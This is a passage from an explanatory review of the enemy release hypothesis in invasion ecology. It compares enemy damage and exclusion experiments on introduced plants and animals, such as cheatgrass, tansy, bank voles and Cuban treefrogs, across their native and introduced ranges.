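Galmán and colleagues reached the opposite result with many more plants. They used data on 788 populations of 503 species from the Herbivory Variability Network, a group of researchers in 34 countries who measure plant damage by a common protocol. Of these populations, 616 were in their native range and 172 in an introduced one. In a typical population, the researchers chose 30 plants at random, along with each one's nearest neighbor of the same species, and estimated how much animals had eaten of each of the 60 plants.

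Damage averaged 5 percent in both native and introduced populations. Galmán and colleagues also compared how evenly the damage was spread among the plants within a population, since uneven attack may limit a population less. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every plant suffers the same damage and close to 1 when a single plant takes nearly all of it. It averaged 0.60 in native populations and 0.62 in introduced ones, so damage was quite uneven in both ranges, to about the same degree.

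They then tested whether other factors had hidden a difference between native and introduced plants. Damage fell from about 8 percent at the equator to 3 percent at 70 degrees of latitude, and it was higher where more plant species grew together. But these patterns were similar for both groups, so accounting for them did not reveal any reduction in enemies.

The network's analysis would probably have detected a general sevenfold difference. If plants lose 5 percent of their tissue at home, a sevenfold reduction would leave introduced plants losing about 0.7 percent, well below the plausible range of 3 to 9 percent that the network estimated for them. But the analysis could have missed a smaller difference, because only ten of the 503 species had been surveyed in both their native and introduced ranges. For the rest, it compared native plants of some species with introduced plants of others.

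That matters because species differ in how much herbivores like them. If a soft-leaved weed lost 10 percent of its tissue at home and loses 5 percent abroad, it has escaped half its damage, but in the network's data it would look the same as the average native plant, which also loses 5 percent. If introduced plants tend to be fast growers with soft leaves, as many are, the equal damage in the two groups could hide a real reduction.

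The ten species surveyed in both ranges also showed no difference. This contradicts Xirocostas and colleagues more directly, although ten species are too few to settle the question. Galmán and colleagues suggest that enemy release may fade once a plant is established, since nearly all their introduced species were already widespread. But the European plants in Australia were widespread too, and they still had far less damage there than in Europe. The result more likely depends on the species and where they were introduced. European herbs in Australia may be an unusually favorable case for enemy release, and the network's worldwide average combines such cases with others in which plants lost few herbivores or soon acquired new ones.

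### Pines, voles and matched origins

Recent surveys often use DNA to identify microbes, so researchers can search for them equally hard in both ranges. Some also try to sample the population the founders came from. Zhao, Nuske and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct foliar fungal communities in Pinus contorta across native and introduced ranges*, did both for lodgepole pine, a North American tree that foresters have planted widely in Sweden and in Patagonia (southern Chile and Argentina).

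Zhao and colleagues sampled ten sites in each of four regions. The Swedish stands had grown from seed collected in northern British Columbia, so the team took its Canadian samples there. The exact origin of the Patagonian trees is unknown, but their traits and anecdotal evidence suggest they came from central Oregon, so the team sampled the US Pacific Northwest for comparison. They collected young and old, healthy and diseased needles from eight trees in each stand, sequenced the fungal DNA, and used a database to identify the fungi that cause plant disease.

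Lodgepole pine needles from Patagonia had fewer kinds of disease-causing fungi than those from the United States. The number did not differ significantly between Sweden and Canada. One possible reason is that Sweden has a native pine, the Scots pine, whose fungi can easily move onto lodgepole pine, while Patagonia has no native pines. Zhao and colleagues had predicted a bigger change in Patagonia for this reason.

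Two pairs of regions cannot prove it, because Sweden and Patagonia differ in many other ways and received different subspecies of the tree. The match is also less certain for Patagonia, where the seed source is inferred rather than documented, and only the Patagonian trees had fewer kinds of pathogen than the native trees they were compared with. In both pairs, pathogens made up a smaller share of the fungal DNA in the introduced range, so the Swedish trees may carry as many kinds of pathogen as the Canadian ones but less of each.

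The comparison for Ireland's bank voles is less closely matched to the source population, but the difference is far larger. The bank vole, a small European rodent, reached southwestern Ireland in the twentieth century, and its mitochondrial DNA suggests it came from Germany. In *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions*, McManus, Galan and colleagues (2026) looked for bacterial DNA in the spleens of 189 Irish voles trapped in 2021 and 221 voles from French forests. They found *Bartonella*, which fleas spread, in 42.5 percent of the French voles and 0.5 percent of the Irish ones (one vole). They found *Mycoplasma haemomuris*, which lice probably spread, in 40.3 percent of the French voles and 1.1 percent of the Irish ones (two voles).

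The researchers had French rather than German voles for comparison, and they could not match the animals by age because the two countries' teams classified ages differently. Either problem could explain a modest difference, but the use of French voles could explain a gap this wide only if the German source population were almost free of bacteria that infect two in five French voles. The team is also unlikely to have missed a common infection. If a bacterium infected 2 percent of the voles, the probability of missing it in a sample of 189 would be 0.98^189, or about 0.02.

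Five other groups of bacteria that McManus and colleagues found in France were missing from the Irish voles, but they were also missing from Irish wood mice, which are native. Ireland may lack these bacteria, or they may be too rare there to detect. In that case, the voles did leave them behind, but any other rodent that settled on the island would have done the same.

The wood mice also show that a shortage of bacteria in the woods does not explain the voles' good health. *Bartonella* infected 56 percent of the Irish wood mice and *Mycoplasma haemomuris* 46 percent, but voles in the same woods rarely catch either. The voles do carry other parasites. Over the whole study, 37 percent of them had protozoans of the family Sarcocystidae, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the wood mice. The French data did not include these protozoans, so they cannot show whether the voles had more or fewer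 of them in their native range.

A survey of slash pine in Brazil included no samples from the tree's native range. In *Low abundance of phytophagous nematodes under invasive exotic Pinus elliottii*, Guerrero, Buscardo and colleagues (2025) counted nematodes in soil from a mountain reserve in the state of São Paulo. The average was 835 per 100 grams of dry soil under native shrubs and grasses, 727 under pines that had invaded this vegetation 20 to 30 years earlier, and 108 in a pine plantation about 65 years old. Only the plantation differed significantly from the others. Plant-eating nematodes, the pine's potential enemies, declined along with the total.

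Guerrero and colleagues interpret this as enemy release, but they compared the pines with native plants in Brazil, and slash pine comes from North America. Showing that the tree has lost nematodes would require counts under slash pine there. The decline in the plantation could also have a simpler explanation, since nematodes that live on the roots of native shrubs will disappear when pines replace the shrubs, whether or not they ever attacked a pine. The counts also covered only the mineral soil, so they omit any nematodes in the layer of decaying needles above it.

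### From missing enemies to a larger population

Surveys in both ranges test the hypothesis's first claim, that a species loses enemies on the way. They also provide some evidence on the third, that enemies in the new range do not replace those it lost. The animals Torchin studied lost 13 parasite species and gained about four, but the new parasites could do as much damage as the old ones.

A simple formula makes clear what is missing. Let M be the average number of individuals of an enemy species on each host, and V the harm that each individual does. The relief that a host gains from its move, R, is then the total harm at home minus the total harm abroad:

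R = Σ(M × V) at home − Σ(M × V) abroad

Σ means adding up M × V over all the enemy species in that range. A list of parasites gives only the number of terms in the sum. Surveys of prevalence give a rough idea of M. Measurements of leaf damage come closer to M × V for herbivores, but they do not show how much the lost leaf reduces the plant's growth or seed production. V is the hardest part to measure, and in the bank voles it may be close to zero for some of the missing bacteria. Recent work suggests that blood-dwelling mycoplasmas such as *Mycoplasma haemomuris* often cause no obvious illness in wild animals. If so, a fall in infection from 40 percent to 1 percent may have done little for the voles.

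A survey of the European green crab came closer to testing the second and fourth links, that enemies limited the population at home and that it grows without them. Torchin, Kevin Lafferty and Armand Kuris compared crabs at European sites with different numbers of a parasitic barnacle that castrates its host. Where the barnacle was common, the crabs were small and scarce. The introduced populations they surveyed had no such barnacles, and their crabs were larger and weighed more in total. Latitude, environmental quality, other parasites and lost limbs, a sign of attacks by predators, did not explain the pattern.

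This is strong circumstantial evidence, not proof, because some unmeasured feature of a shore could still favor barnacles and hold back crabs. It also leaves out the fifth link, the advantage over native competitors. How well a green crab competes with California's native crabs depends partly on the parasites those native crabs carry, and comparing green crabs only with each other can't measure that.

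## Comparisons of introduced species with their native neighbours

An introduced species competes with neighbouring species that have enemies of their own. Suppose insects eat 20 percent of a plant's leaf area in its native range and 6 percent in its introduced range. A biogeographic comparison would show that the plant has escaped more than two-thirds of the damage. But if insects also eat 6 percent of the leaf area of the native plants beside it, the escape gives it no advantage over them. In *Biotic interactions and plant invasions*, Mitchell, Agrawal and colleagues separate the question of why an introduced population does better than its own species does at home from the question of why it does better than its new neighbours.

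Community comparisons bear on the third and fifth links of the hypothesis, that local enemies do not replace the lost ones and that the introduced species gains an advantage over native competitors. They cannot show that a species has lost enemies. A plant with bitter leaves may suffer little damage on every continent, yet seem to have escaped its enemies when compared with its new neighbors. In the tally by Colautti and colleagues, introduced species suffered less than their native neighbors in only four of 13 such comparisons.

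### Grasses, and fifteen pairs of plants

Some studies found the opposite pattern, including Keith Clay's 1995 comparison of grass pathogens in the United States, in which native grasses had fewer pathogen species on average than introduced ones. The size of a grass's range predicted its number of pathogens better than its origin did.

The finding is hard to interpret, though, because a wide range is itself a sign of success. If an introduced grass spreads first and picks up pathogens afterwards, having many pathogens today does not show how many it had while spreading.

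Anurag Agrawal and Peter Kotanen avoided the problem of uneven records by growing the plants themselves. They sowed 30 species at a University of Toronto field station near Newmarket, Ontario, and left them exposed to the local insects, according to *alien invasion* (2003), an article in the university's student newspaper, The Varsity. The species formed 15 pairs, each with one native and one introduced plant of the same genus. Growing them all in one place removed differences in soil, weather and insects, and pairing relatives reduced differences in leaf chemistry and growth.

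The introduced plants suffered as much leaf damage as the natives or more. Some had less damage than their native partners, but many did not, and the overall trend was the opposite of what the enemy release hypothesis predicts. Colautti and colleagues note that the abundance or invasiveness of the introduced species did not easily explain which ones had less damage.

Comparing introduced plants with native species of the same genus selects the introduced plants that local insects are most likely to eat, because an insect that eats one member of a genus can often eat another. This is a fair test for a plant with close relatives in Ontario, but it does not show what happens to a eucalyptus in California, where no native species belongs to its genus.

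The trend also did not hold up when the team went back to the same 30 species. In the new experiments, the introduced plants lost less leaf to insects on average than the natives did. Soil microbes held them back half as much, and fungi and viruses tended to attack them less. But a plant that escaped one kind of enemy often did not escape the others, and in many pairs the differences canceled out. Leaf damage in a single season is therefore a poor guide to whether a species has escaped its enemies overall. The team suggested that introduced plants may spread during periods when the balance of enemy attack favors them.

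### Botanical gardens and a Pacific island

Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, compared far more species, surveying 2,752 in 15 botanical gardens from Bern in Switzerland to Trondheim in Norway. These gardens grow introduced plants that have naturalized in the surrounding country next to others that never have. If escaping herbivores helps plants to naturalize, the naturalized ones should have the least damage.

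Ivison and colleagues found less chewing damage on introduced plants that had never naturalized than on native plants, but no clear difference between naturalized plants and natives. On the scale of their statistical model, zero means the same damage as on natives and a negative number means less. The estimate was −0.18 for plants that had never naturalized (95 percent interval −0.28 to −0.08) and −0.11 for naturalized plants (−0.25 to 0.03). Ivison and colleagues suggest that local herbivores have come to recognize naturalized plants as food because these plants are more common and have probably been there longer. Naturalized plants succeed even though herbivores eat them about as much as they eat natives.

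The survey provides only weak evidence that the two groups of introduced plants differ. The interval for naturalized plants includes zero, but it also includes −0.18, and a direct comparison of the two groups found no clear difference. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that plants lose their relief from enemies as they naturalize, though it does count against the idea that naturalized plants escaped the most.

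Gardens are also not well suited to studying the effects of herbivores, because gardeners water, weed and space their plants. The surveyors usually examined only one specimen of each species. They judged each species' success from databases of where it grows wild, so they could not tell how much the damage harmed the plants they examined.

A survey of wild trees on Moʻorea, in the Society Islands of French Polynesia, produced a much wider gap. In *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores*, Supple and Lee (2026) studied 12 common woody species in a rainforest valley: four native, four naturalized but not invasive, and four invasive, including the African tulip tree and miconia. They collected 50 freshly fallen leaves under each of five trees per species, 3,000 in all, and sorted the marks on them into types such as holes, mines (tunnels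 inside the leaf) and galls (swellings around an insect). Fallen leaves keep marks made throughout their lives, including those made high in the canopy, where insect collectors seldom reach.

| | Native | Naturalized, not invasive | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with any damage | 96% | 89% | 68% |
| Leaf area damaged | 13.4% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Types of damage found | 77 | 55 | 33 |

Supple and Lee found that the invasive species had far less leaf area damaged than the native and naturalized species, which did not differ significantly from each other. They conclude that enemy release probably helped the invasive trees and that insects may be holding the naturalized ones back.

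With four species in each group, one or two unusual ones could produce much of the pattern. Insects have also had much less time to adapt to miconia and the African tulip tree, which arrived in the 1930s, than to three of the four naturalized species, which Polynesian settlers brought centuries ago. If the invasive trees shed their leaves sooner, as fast-growing trees often do, their leaves would show less damage at the same rate of attack because they had less time to accumulate it.

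The gap on Moʻorea is not typical of the world. The published version of the Herbivory Variability Network's analysis, *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* (Galmán, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), split the introduced populations by whether they were locally invasive. The invasive ones had the same average damage as native plants, and the others had only a percentage point more.

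### Treefrogs in Florida

The Cuban treefrog, a Caribbean species, now lives in Florida, where it eats native treefrogs and competes with them. Ortega, Price and colleagues (2015) found in *Acquired and introduced macroparasites of the invasive Cuban treefrog, Osteopilus septentrionalis* that it has left some of its parasitic worms behind and picked up others locally. In theory, the frog is a good candidate for enemy release.

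Roznik, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Elucidating mechanisms of invasion success*, tested whether the Cuban treefrog's missing worms give it an advantage over the native frogs. They treated Cuban and native treefrogs with a deworming drug at six of 12 wetlands, and followed more than 4,000 marked frogs for a year. If worms burden the natives more than the invader, the drug should help the natives more, but growth and survival responded to the treatment in much the same way in both.

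The invader has other advantages. *Is invasion success explained by enemy release?* (Roznik, 2020) reports that male Cuban treefrogs mature in less than half the time that native males need. Females grow to at least twice the size of native females and lay much larger clutches. These traits might allow the species to take over a pond with or without its parasitic worms.

Roznik adds that the frogs had been in the area for 20 years, and that release could still help at the front of the invasion, where parasites may lag behind. The drug also acted only on worms, but the experiment is still one of the more informative community comparisons because the team changed the number of enemies instead of just counting them.

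### Relatives, specialists and generalists

Much of the disagreement between these studies may arise from differences in which enemies do the damage. A specialist insect finds its host by particular smells and tolerates particular toxins, which close relatives of the host are likely to share. Kotanen (2009), in *Escape of invasive plants from herbivory*, therefore expects the damage to an introduced plant to depend on how distantly it is related to the native flora. In Ontario, introduced plants only distantly related to the native members of their family tended to suffer less damage, both in a common garden and in the wild, but the scatter was so wide that relatedness would be of little use for predicting the fate of any one species.

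Lantana and golden dewdrop are an exception on Moʻorea. They belong to the same family, neither has a native relative on the island, and they probably arrived at around the same time. Yet lantana, which is invasive there, had the least damage of all the plants in the survey, while golden dewdrop, which is not, had about as much as the natives. Neither kinship nor time since arrival can explain this difference. Leaf chemistry might, but Supple and Lee did not measure it.

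Generalist herbivores, unlike specialists, eat many unrelated plants and so don't need a familiar one. Morrison and Hay (2011), in *Herbivore Preference for Native vs. Exotic Plants*, offered five generalist herbivores a choice between native and introduced freshwater plants, in nine pairs from the same families. Four of the five preferred the introduced plants, by factors of 2.4 to 17.3. South American apple snails preferred North American plants, while a North American crayfish preferred plants from South America, Asia and Australia, which would not be expected if plants from some continents were simply tastier. The animals seem to favor plants that did not evolve with them, presumably because the plants' defenses work less well against them.

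An introduced species should therefore gain most where it has no close relatives and specialists do most of the damage. Where generalists such as snails, grasshoppers or deer do most of the damage, it may gain nothing or end up worse off than the natives. The Moʻorea trees fit this pattern only in part. They had fewer of the galls and mines that specialists make, as expected, but they also had less of the chewing damage that generalists do. Unpalatable or short-lived leaves seem to explain this better than the absence of a few specialists.

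### Naive newcomers and tolerant ones

The increased susceptibility hypothesis of Colautti and colleagues proposes, contrary to enemy release, that a few new enemies could harm an introduced population more than its many old ones did. A small founding group carries only some of the resistance genes of its source population, and its defenses may also fail against local enemies with which it has no evolutionary history. Each problem can make the other worse. If the hypothesis is right, managers could try using native enemies against a newly founded invasive population, which would avoid the risks of importing foreign ones.

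Morrison and Hay's feeding trials support the part about unfamiliar enemies, as does a pooled analysis of 63 field experiments, in which native herbivores suppressed introduced plants. Neither tests the part about lost genes. To test that, ecologists would have to compare introduced populations that started with few founders to ones that started with many, and see whether the same enemies harm the less diverse populations more.

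Surveys of established species may understate how vulnerable introduced species are to local enemies, because the species those enemies killed off are no longer there to measure. The botanical gardens offer a partial check, since gardeners there tend introduced species that have never naturalized. Those species had less leaf damage than natives, so leaf-eaters are probably not the usual reason they failed to spread.

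An introduced species that takes as much damage as its neighbors can also have an advantage if the damage reduces its growth or reproduction less, a trait ecologists call tolerance. If insects eat a tenth of the leaves on each of two plants, and one then makes 30 percent fewer seeds and the other 5 percent fewer, a leaf survey would score them as equal even though the second plant has a large advantage. In one experiment with vines, invasive species coped better with clipping than native and non-invasive introduced species, and some grew faster after it. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* reports a similar case, in which introduced plants dominated even though herbivores reached 72 percent more biomass on them than on natives.

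The Cuban treefrog may also be tolerant of its parasites. In laboratory infections with a gut worm that seems to have come to Florida from Cuba, a native treefrog shed fewer worms than the Cuban treefrog but lost more weight. The deworming experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because infections in the wild are lighter or involve other worms.

Tolerance is an alternative to release because it doesn't depend on losing enemies, but for the same reason it doesn't easily explain why a species is more common abroad than at home. A plant that tolerates damage in Ontario presumably tolerated it in Europe too, unless it evolved tolerance after arriving. It would gain from the move only if its new neighbours were less tolerant than its old ones. Colautti and colleagues do not rule tolerance out, but they think it is too early to invoke it when so few researchers have compared the same species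 both between continents and with its native neighbours. Until someone shows otherwise, they would assume that introduced species are no more released from enemies than native ones.

### The choice of neighbor

Every community comparison depends on which native species the researchers choose. If the introduced species have softer leaves than the natives beside them, they may have escaped enemies even if both groups suffer equal damage. The Herbivory Variability Network's worldwide averages have the same problem. If insects eat an introduced species less, the cause may be its chemistry, its size or the month it comes into leaf, rather than escape from enemies. Choosing pairs from the same genus reduces these differences but doesn't remove them, and it excludes introduced species with no native relatives, which have the best chance of escaping specialists.

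Even a perfect match would not show whether the invader's position relative to its neighbors had changed. Suppose that it loses 12 percent of its leaves at home, where its neighbors lose 8 percent, and that in the new range it and its neighbors all lose 6 percent. A survey in the new range would find no difference and count against enemy release, although the plant no longer has a disadvantage of four percentage points. To detect this change, ecologists would have to measure the invader and its neighbors in both ranges, which takes four sets of measurements instead of two.

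## Experiments that remove the enemies

To find out how well a species would do without its enemies, ecologists protect some individuals from them and leave others exposed. The strongest experiments do this in both the native and introduced ranges. If the hypothesis is right, protection should help the species a lot in its native range, where its old enemies still attack it, and much less in its introduced range.

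One way to express the harm that enemies do in each range is the share of performance that exposed individuals lose:

enemy effect = 1 − (exposed ÷ protected)

Performance here can mean survival, weight or the number of seedlings. The formula uses the share of performance lost to enemies because plants often grow larger abroad for other reasons. Suppose that protected plants weigh 20 grams at home and exposed ones 10, while abroad they weigh 100 and 80. Enemies took half of the plant's potential weight at home and only a fifth abroad, which fits the hypothesis, although the loss in grams was larger abroad (20 versus 10). The share is usually the better guide, since a plant that makes half as many seeds leaves about half as many offspring, whatever its size.

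Ecologists rarely exclude enemies in both the native and introduced ranges. Of the 12 biogeographic comparisons that Colautti and colleagues reviewed, only four excluded enemies, and only two of those supported the hypothesis unconditionally. Fifteen years later, Lucero, Schaffner and colleagues (2019) reported in *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum* that such experiments were still scarce, and they knew of none that had used cages to exclude generalist herbivores in both ranges. Keane and Crawley had assumed that generalists do about as much harm in the introduced range as in the native one, which may have made such a test seem unnecessary.

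These experiments are also hard to carry out. A team needs partners on two continents who follow the same protocol, and half the work is planting a weed where it is already a pest. Lucero and colleagues collected and destroyed every plant that came up in their American plots. Nearly all the experiments use land plants, which are easier to cage or spray than fish or crabs.

Protecting a plant can also affect it in ways unrelated to enemies, because a cage casts shade and a pesticide spray contains water. Experimenters therefore give the exposed plants a cage with a hole in it or a spray of plain water.

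### A tropical shrub in forest and in the open

*Clidemia hirta* is a shrub from Central and South America. In its native range it grows in open places but not in the forest understory, while in Hawaii it invades forests. DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes (2004), in *Natural-enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*, tested whether enemies keep it out of the forest in its native range. They planted it in forest understory and in open sites in both Costa Rica and Hawaii, and sprayed the plants with insecticide, fungicide, both or only water.

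In the Costa Rican forest, survival was 12 percent higher with insecticide than with water, 19 percent higher with fungicide and 41 percent higher with both, which is more than the two separate gains added together. Insect wounds may let fungi in, or a plant may survive one kind of attack but not two. An experiment with only one pesticide would have underestimated the enemies' effect.

Neither pesticide affected survival in the open Costa Rican sites or anywhere in Hawaii. The fungicide made surviving plants grow faster in both Costa Rican habitats, but not in Hawaii, so fungi seem to have slowed the shrub's growth even where they did not kill it.

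Unsprayed plants in Costa Rica had lost five times as much leaf area as those in Hawaii, and the damage was about the same in the forest as in the open. A survey of leaf damage would therefore not have shown the difference between the two habitats. The same damage was probably deadlier in the forest because a plant in deep shade has little energy to replace lost leaves.

This experiment is unusual because it explains where a species can live as well as how large it grows. Inherited change is unlikely to explain the result, since DeWalt (2003) grew Hawaiian and Costa Rican plants together and found few important differences in growth. The shrubs in Hawaii seem to have benefited directly from the absence of their enemies, an effect called regulatory release.

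*Clidemia* may get less relief from herbivores where it has native relatives. On Borneo, which has native shrubs of the same family, herbivores had damaged a median of 79 percent of the leaves on each *Clidemia* plant, compared with 93 percent on the natives. *Clidemia* was more damaged when it grew near heavily damaged native shrubs, and the more damaged plants had fewer reproductive organs. Herbivores may be part of the reason the species has been less successful on Borneo than on islands without native relatives, although nobody removed the herbivores to check.

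### Rodents and cheatgrass

Cheatgrass is an annual grass from Eurasia and northern Africa. Botanists first noted it around 1900 in the Great Basin, the dry interior of the western United States, where it now dominates at least 650,000 square kilometers. Rodents eat its seeds in both its native and invaded ranges, so it is a good species for testing whether a plant can escape generalist enemies.

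Lucero and colleagues worked at four sites in northeastern Iran and five in the Great Basin. At seven stations per site, they sowed 100 cheatgrass seeds in a closed wire cage and 100 in a cage with a hole large enough for rodents. They added no seed to a third cage, also closed, to measure how many plants came up from seed already in the soil. They buried the sown seeds half a centimeter deep, where birds and insects were unlikely to find them, and counted the plants a year later.

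| Plants per cage, from 100 sown seeds | Iran | Great Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cage | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| Open cage | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Enemy effect | 59% | 2% |

Very few plants grew in cages without added seed in either country. Rodents thus removed more than half of the potential plants in Iran and almost none in the Great Basin.

The team also set out dishes that each held 3 grams of seed, one dish with cheatgrass and three with native grasses. Rodents in the Great Basin took 1.3 grams of cheatgrass and 2.3 to 2.9 grams of each native grass. Rodents in Iran took about as much cheatgrass as most other grasses. The American rodents, mainly deer mice, pocket mice, kangaroo rats and chipmunks, did not evolve with cheatgrass and may find its seeds unfamiliar, poor in nutrients or awkward to handle.

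Morrison and Hay found the opposite, with four of their five generalists preferring the introduced plants. Whether generalists prefer or avoid an unfamiliar plant seems to depend on both the plant and the animal, so one cannot assume that they will resist every introduced plant.

Rodents in the Great Basin took more seed than those in Iran (2.3 grams versus 0.8, averaged over all the dishes), including more cheatgrass, so cheatgrass's escape wasn't due to fewer or less hungry seed-eaters. This makes the cage result harder to explain, because animals that eat cheatgrass from a dish might be expected to dig up at least some of the sown seed. Perhaps 100 buried seeds of a grass they like less weren't worth the effort when better food was nearby.

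In the closed cages, which kept out all rodents, only 11 of 100 seeds produced plants in the Great Basin, compared with 26 in Iran. This may be because the American seed was four years old and the Iranian seed was fresh. Another possible cause is a fungus that kills many cheatgrass seeds in the Great Basin and that nobody has reported from Iran. If the fungus is responsible, cheatgrass encountered a new enemy in the Great Basin even though it had escaped an old one.

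Cheatgrass also gains an advantage over its neighbors, as the enemy release hypothesis predicts. In earlier work across about 80,000 square kilometers of the Great Basin, Lucero and Ragan Callaway found that rodents cut the establishment of several native grasses by more than 80 percent each but had no effect on cheatgrass.

### Two plants that traded continents

Common tansy went from Europe to North America in the seventeenth century, and Canada goldenrod went the other way. Both are now invasive where they were introduced, and they often grow side by side on both continents. Lucero, Mahdavi Arab and colleagues (2020), in *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition*, could therefore use the same gardens to test each plant in its native and introduced ranges.

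Researchers planted 90 plots in each of three countries, Germany, Hungary and the United States. Each plot held six plants: all tansy, all goldenrod, or three of each. They sprayed half of the plots with insecticide over two summers and then weighed the plants. In a second experiment, they took soil from the Hungarian and American gardens, sterilized half of each sample with pressurized steam, and grew seedlings in the sterilized and live soil.

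Tansy had escaped insects, and goldenrod had escaped harmful soil organisms. Insecticide made tansy at least 10 grams heavier in its native Europe and had no effect in America, as enemy release predicts. Sterilizing the soil made tansy seedlings heavier by about the same amount on both continents, 0.26 grams in Hungary and 0.22 grams in the United States. Insecticide had no effect on goldenrod on either continent. Sterilizing the soil made goldenrod seedlings 0.23 grams heavier in the United States, where the plant is native, but had no effect in Hungary.

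Tansy supported the hypothesis in the insect tests but not in the soil tests, and the results for goldenrod were the reverse. An ecologist's conclusion about either plant would therefore have depended on which test they ran.

Even for tansy, the benefit of insecticide disappeared when goldenrod grew in the same plot. Tansy grew larger beside goldenrod than among other tansy only when it was unsprayed, so goldenrod was probably shielding it from insects. Tansy may therefore gain little from losing its insects in a European meadow full of goldenrod.

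Escape from insects also explains only a small part of why tansy grew heavier in America. Insecticide added roughly 10 grams to the plants in Europe, but American plants were at least 64 grams heavier than European ones, whether or not the team had sprayed them. Soil, climate or something else about the American garden must account for most of the gap, and nobody can tell which from a single garden in the United States.

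Leaf damage was again a poor measure of harm to the plant. Insects attacked tansy most in Hungary, but the Hungarian plants were about 33 grams heavier than the German ones. Lucero and colleagues checked leaf damage only to confirm that the insecticide worked, and rightly did not use it to measure enemy release.

The goldenrod result is the hardest to accept, because earlier experiments had found that insects control the plant's growth, reproduction and population dynamics in North America, as *Release from Above- and Belowground Insect Herbivory Mediates Invasion Dynamics* reports. Two summers may have been too short a test for a plant that lives for many years and spreads by underground stems. The two halves of the experiment may also have used different plants. The same article notes that European goldenrod resembles a close relative, *Solidago altissima*, more than *Solidago canadensis*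 in the strict sense, and that breeders have probably altered it.

### Sterilized soil

Soil contains many of a plant's most damaging enemies, including fungi, nematodes and fungus-like oomycetes. They are hard to count but easy to kill, so ecologists often test their effects by growing plants in live and sterilized soil from the plant's native and introduced ranges.

Black cherry, a North American tree, has invaded the forests of northwestern Europe. *Plant-soil biota interactions and spatial distribution of black cherry* (Reinhart, Packer and colleagues, 2003) compared the effects of soil organisms in the two regions and found that excluding them helped seedlings more in American soil than in European soil. *Soil feedback and pathogen activity* (Reinhart, Royo and colleagues, 2005) traced the harm in American soil to oomycetes, which reduced seedling survival throughout the tree's range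 in the eastern United States. At two of three field sites, fungicide reduced the number of seedlings that died before emerging. Few other cases offer such good evidence for the second link, because the team both identified the enemy and tested its effect outdoors.

Spotted knapweed went from Europe to North America in the late 1800s and has spread to all 50 US states, Blackman reports in *How invasive plants get that way*. For *Soil biota and exotic plant invasion* (2004), Callaway, Thelen and colleagues grew it in soil from both continents. As with black cherry, sterilizing the soil improved the plant's growth more in soil from its native range, Europe, than in soil from North America.

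Callaway and colleagues also examined what happens when a plant changes the soil it grows in. Roots feed the microbes around them, so a plant may build up its own pathogens, and the next seedling in the same spot does worse. This effect, called negative feedback, can hold a population down because the enemies become more common wherever the plant does. Knapweed seems to experience negative feedback in Europe, whereas in North America it gathers soil organisms that help it. Maron, Klironomos and colleagues (2014), in *Invasive plants escape from suppressive soil biota at regional scales*, extended the comparison to six European plants widespread in North American grasslands and concluded that such invaders leave harmful soil organisms behind.

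All these experiments share a weakness, which is that sterilization also kills the organisms that help plants, such as mycorrhizal fungi, which supply roots with nutrients. The comparison between live and sterile soil measures only the balance of harm and help. If pathogens take a share p of a plant's growth and helpful microbes add a share h, then roughly:

growth in live soil = growth in sterile soil × (1 − p) × (1 + h)

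Suppose that pathogens reduce a plant's growth by 30 percent both at home and abroad, but helpful microbes increase it by 10 percent at home and 40 percent abroad. Live soil then supports 77 percent as much growth as sterile soil at home and 98 percent abroad. Sterilizing the soil would improve growth by 30 percent at home and 2 percent abroad, which looks like a clear case of enemy release even though the pathogens do the same harm in both places. For this reason, Colautti and colleagues warn against using such experiments as evidence for the hypothesis.

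The knapweed's advantage could come partly from new microbial partners. *Soil fungi alter interactions between the invader Centaurea Maculosa* (Callaway, Thelen and colleagues, 2004) reports a separate field experiment in which a fungicide also reduced the mycorrhizal fungi on knapweed roots. The paper describes the effects of local soil microbes on the invader as often beneficial. In the greenhouse, the source of the soil organisms made no difference to knapweed grown without native competitors. The effects appeared only when knapweed, native plants and microbes were all present, so a test with one seedling per pot can miss them.

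The same problem makes it hard to explain why, in Beckstead and Parker's sterilization experiments, European beachgrass gained nothing from its shortage of nematodes. The missing nematodes may have been nearly harmless. Other soil organisms may have taken over their role, in which case the third link failed, not the second. Or the plants may have lost useful microbes along with harmful ones. Telling these explanations apart would require adding organisms back to sterile soil one group at a time.

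Greenhouse results also depend on which soil researchers collect. For a close relative of Canada goldenrod, the strength of soil feedback varied two- to tenfold among sites and source populations. Researchers who compare one soil from each continent could easily mistake this local variation for a difference between the native and introduced ranges.

### What the experiments show when pooled

Parker, Burkepile and Hay published the largest early synthesis of herbivore removal in 2006. They pooled 63 field studies covering more than 100 introduced plant species, according to *Enemy Release Hypothesis (ERH)*, an online review by Norris-Tull (2020). Researchers followed whole plant communities in 35 of the studies and particular introduced species in the other 28. The herbivores ranged from bison and cattle to fish and insects.

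Parker and colleagues found that native herbivores strongly suppressed introduced plants, while introduced herbivores made those plants more dominant. The relative abundance of introduced plants was 52 percent higher in communities grazed by introduced herbivores than in those grazed by native ones. They concluded that biotic resistance explains the pattern better than enemy release does.

The 52 percent is a difference in relative abundance, which can rise without any increase in introduced plants. If introduced plants cover 20 square meters and native plants cover 80, the introduced share is 20 percent. If cattle eat the native plants down to 46 square meters, the introduced share rises by about half, to roughly 30 percent, even though introduced plants still cover 20 square meters. Parker and colleagues did find that introduced herbivores suppressed native plants. Colautti and colleagues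 had already named this possibility the "enemy of my enemy" hypothesis, in which an introduced species benefits because an enemy from its native range harms its new competitors more than it harms the introduced species.

The synthesis is strong evidence against the assumption that local enemies ignore newcomers. It is weaker evidence against enemy release, because it has no matching measurements from the plants' native ranges. For example, a plant that loses 20 percent of its growth to deer in America may have lost 50 percent to herbivores in Europe.

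Parker and colleagues also found that native vertebrates reduced the survival of introduced plants three to five times as much as native insects and other invertebrates did. Many exclusion experiments overlook these larger animals. The tansy and goldenrod gardens, for example, were fenced to keep out mammals, so they tested only the effects of smaller enemies. The tansy experiment could not have detected a difference between America and Europe in how much tansy deer or rabbits eat.

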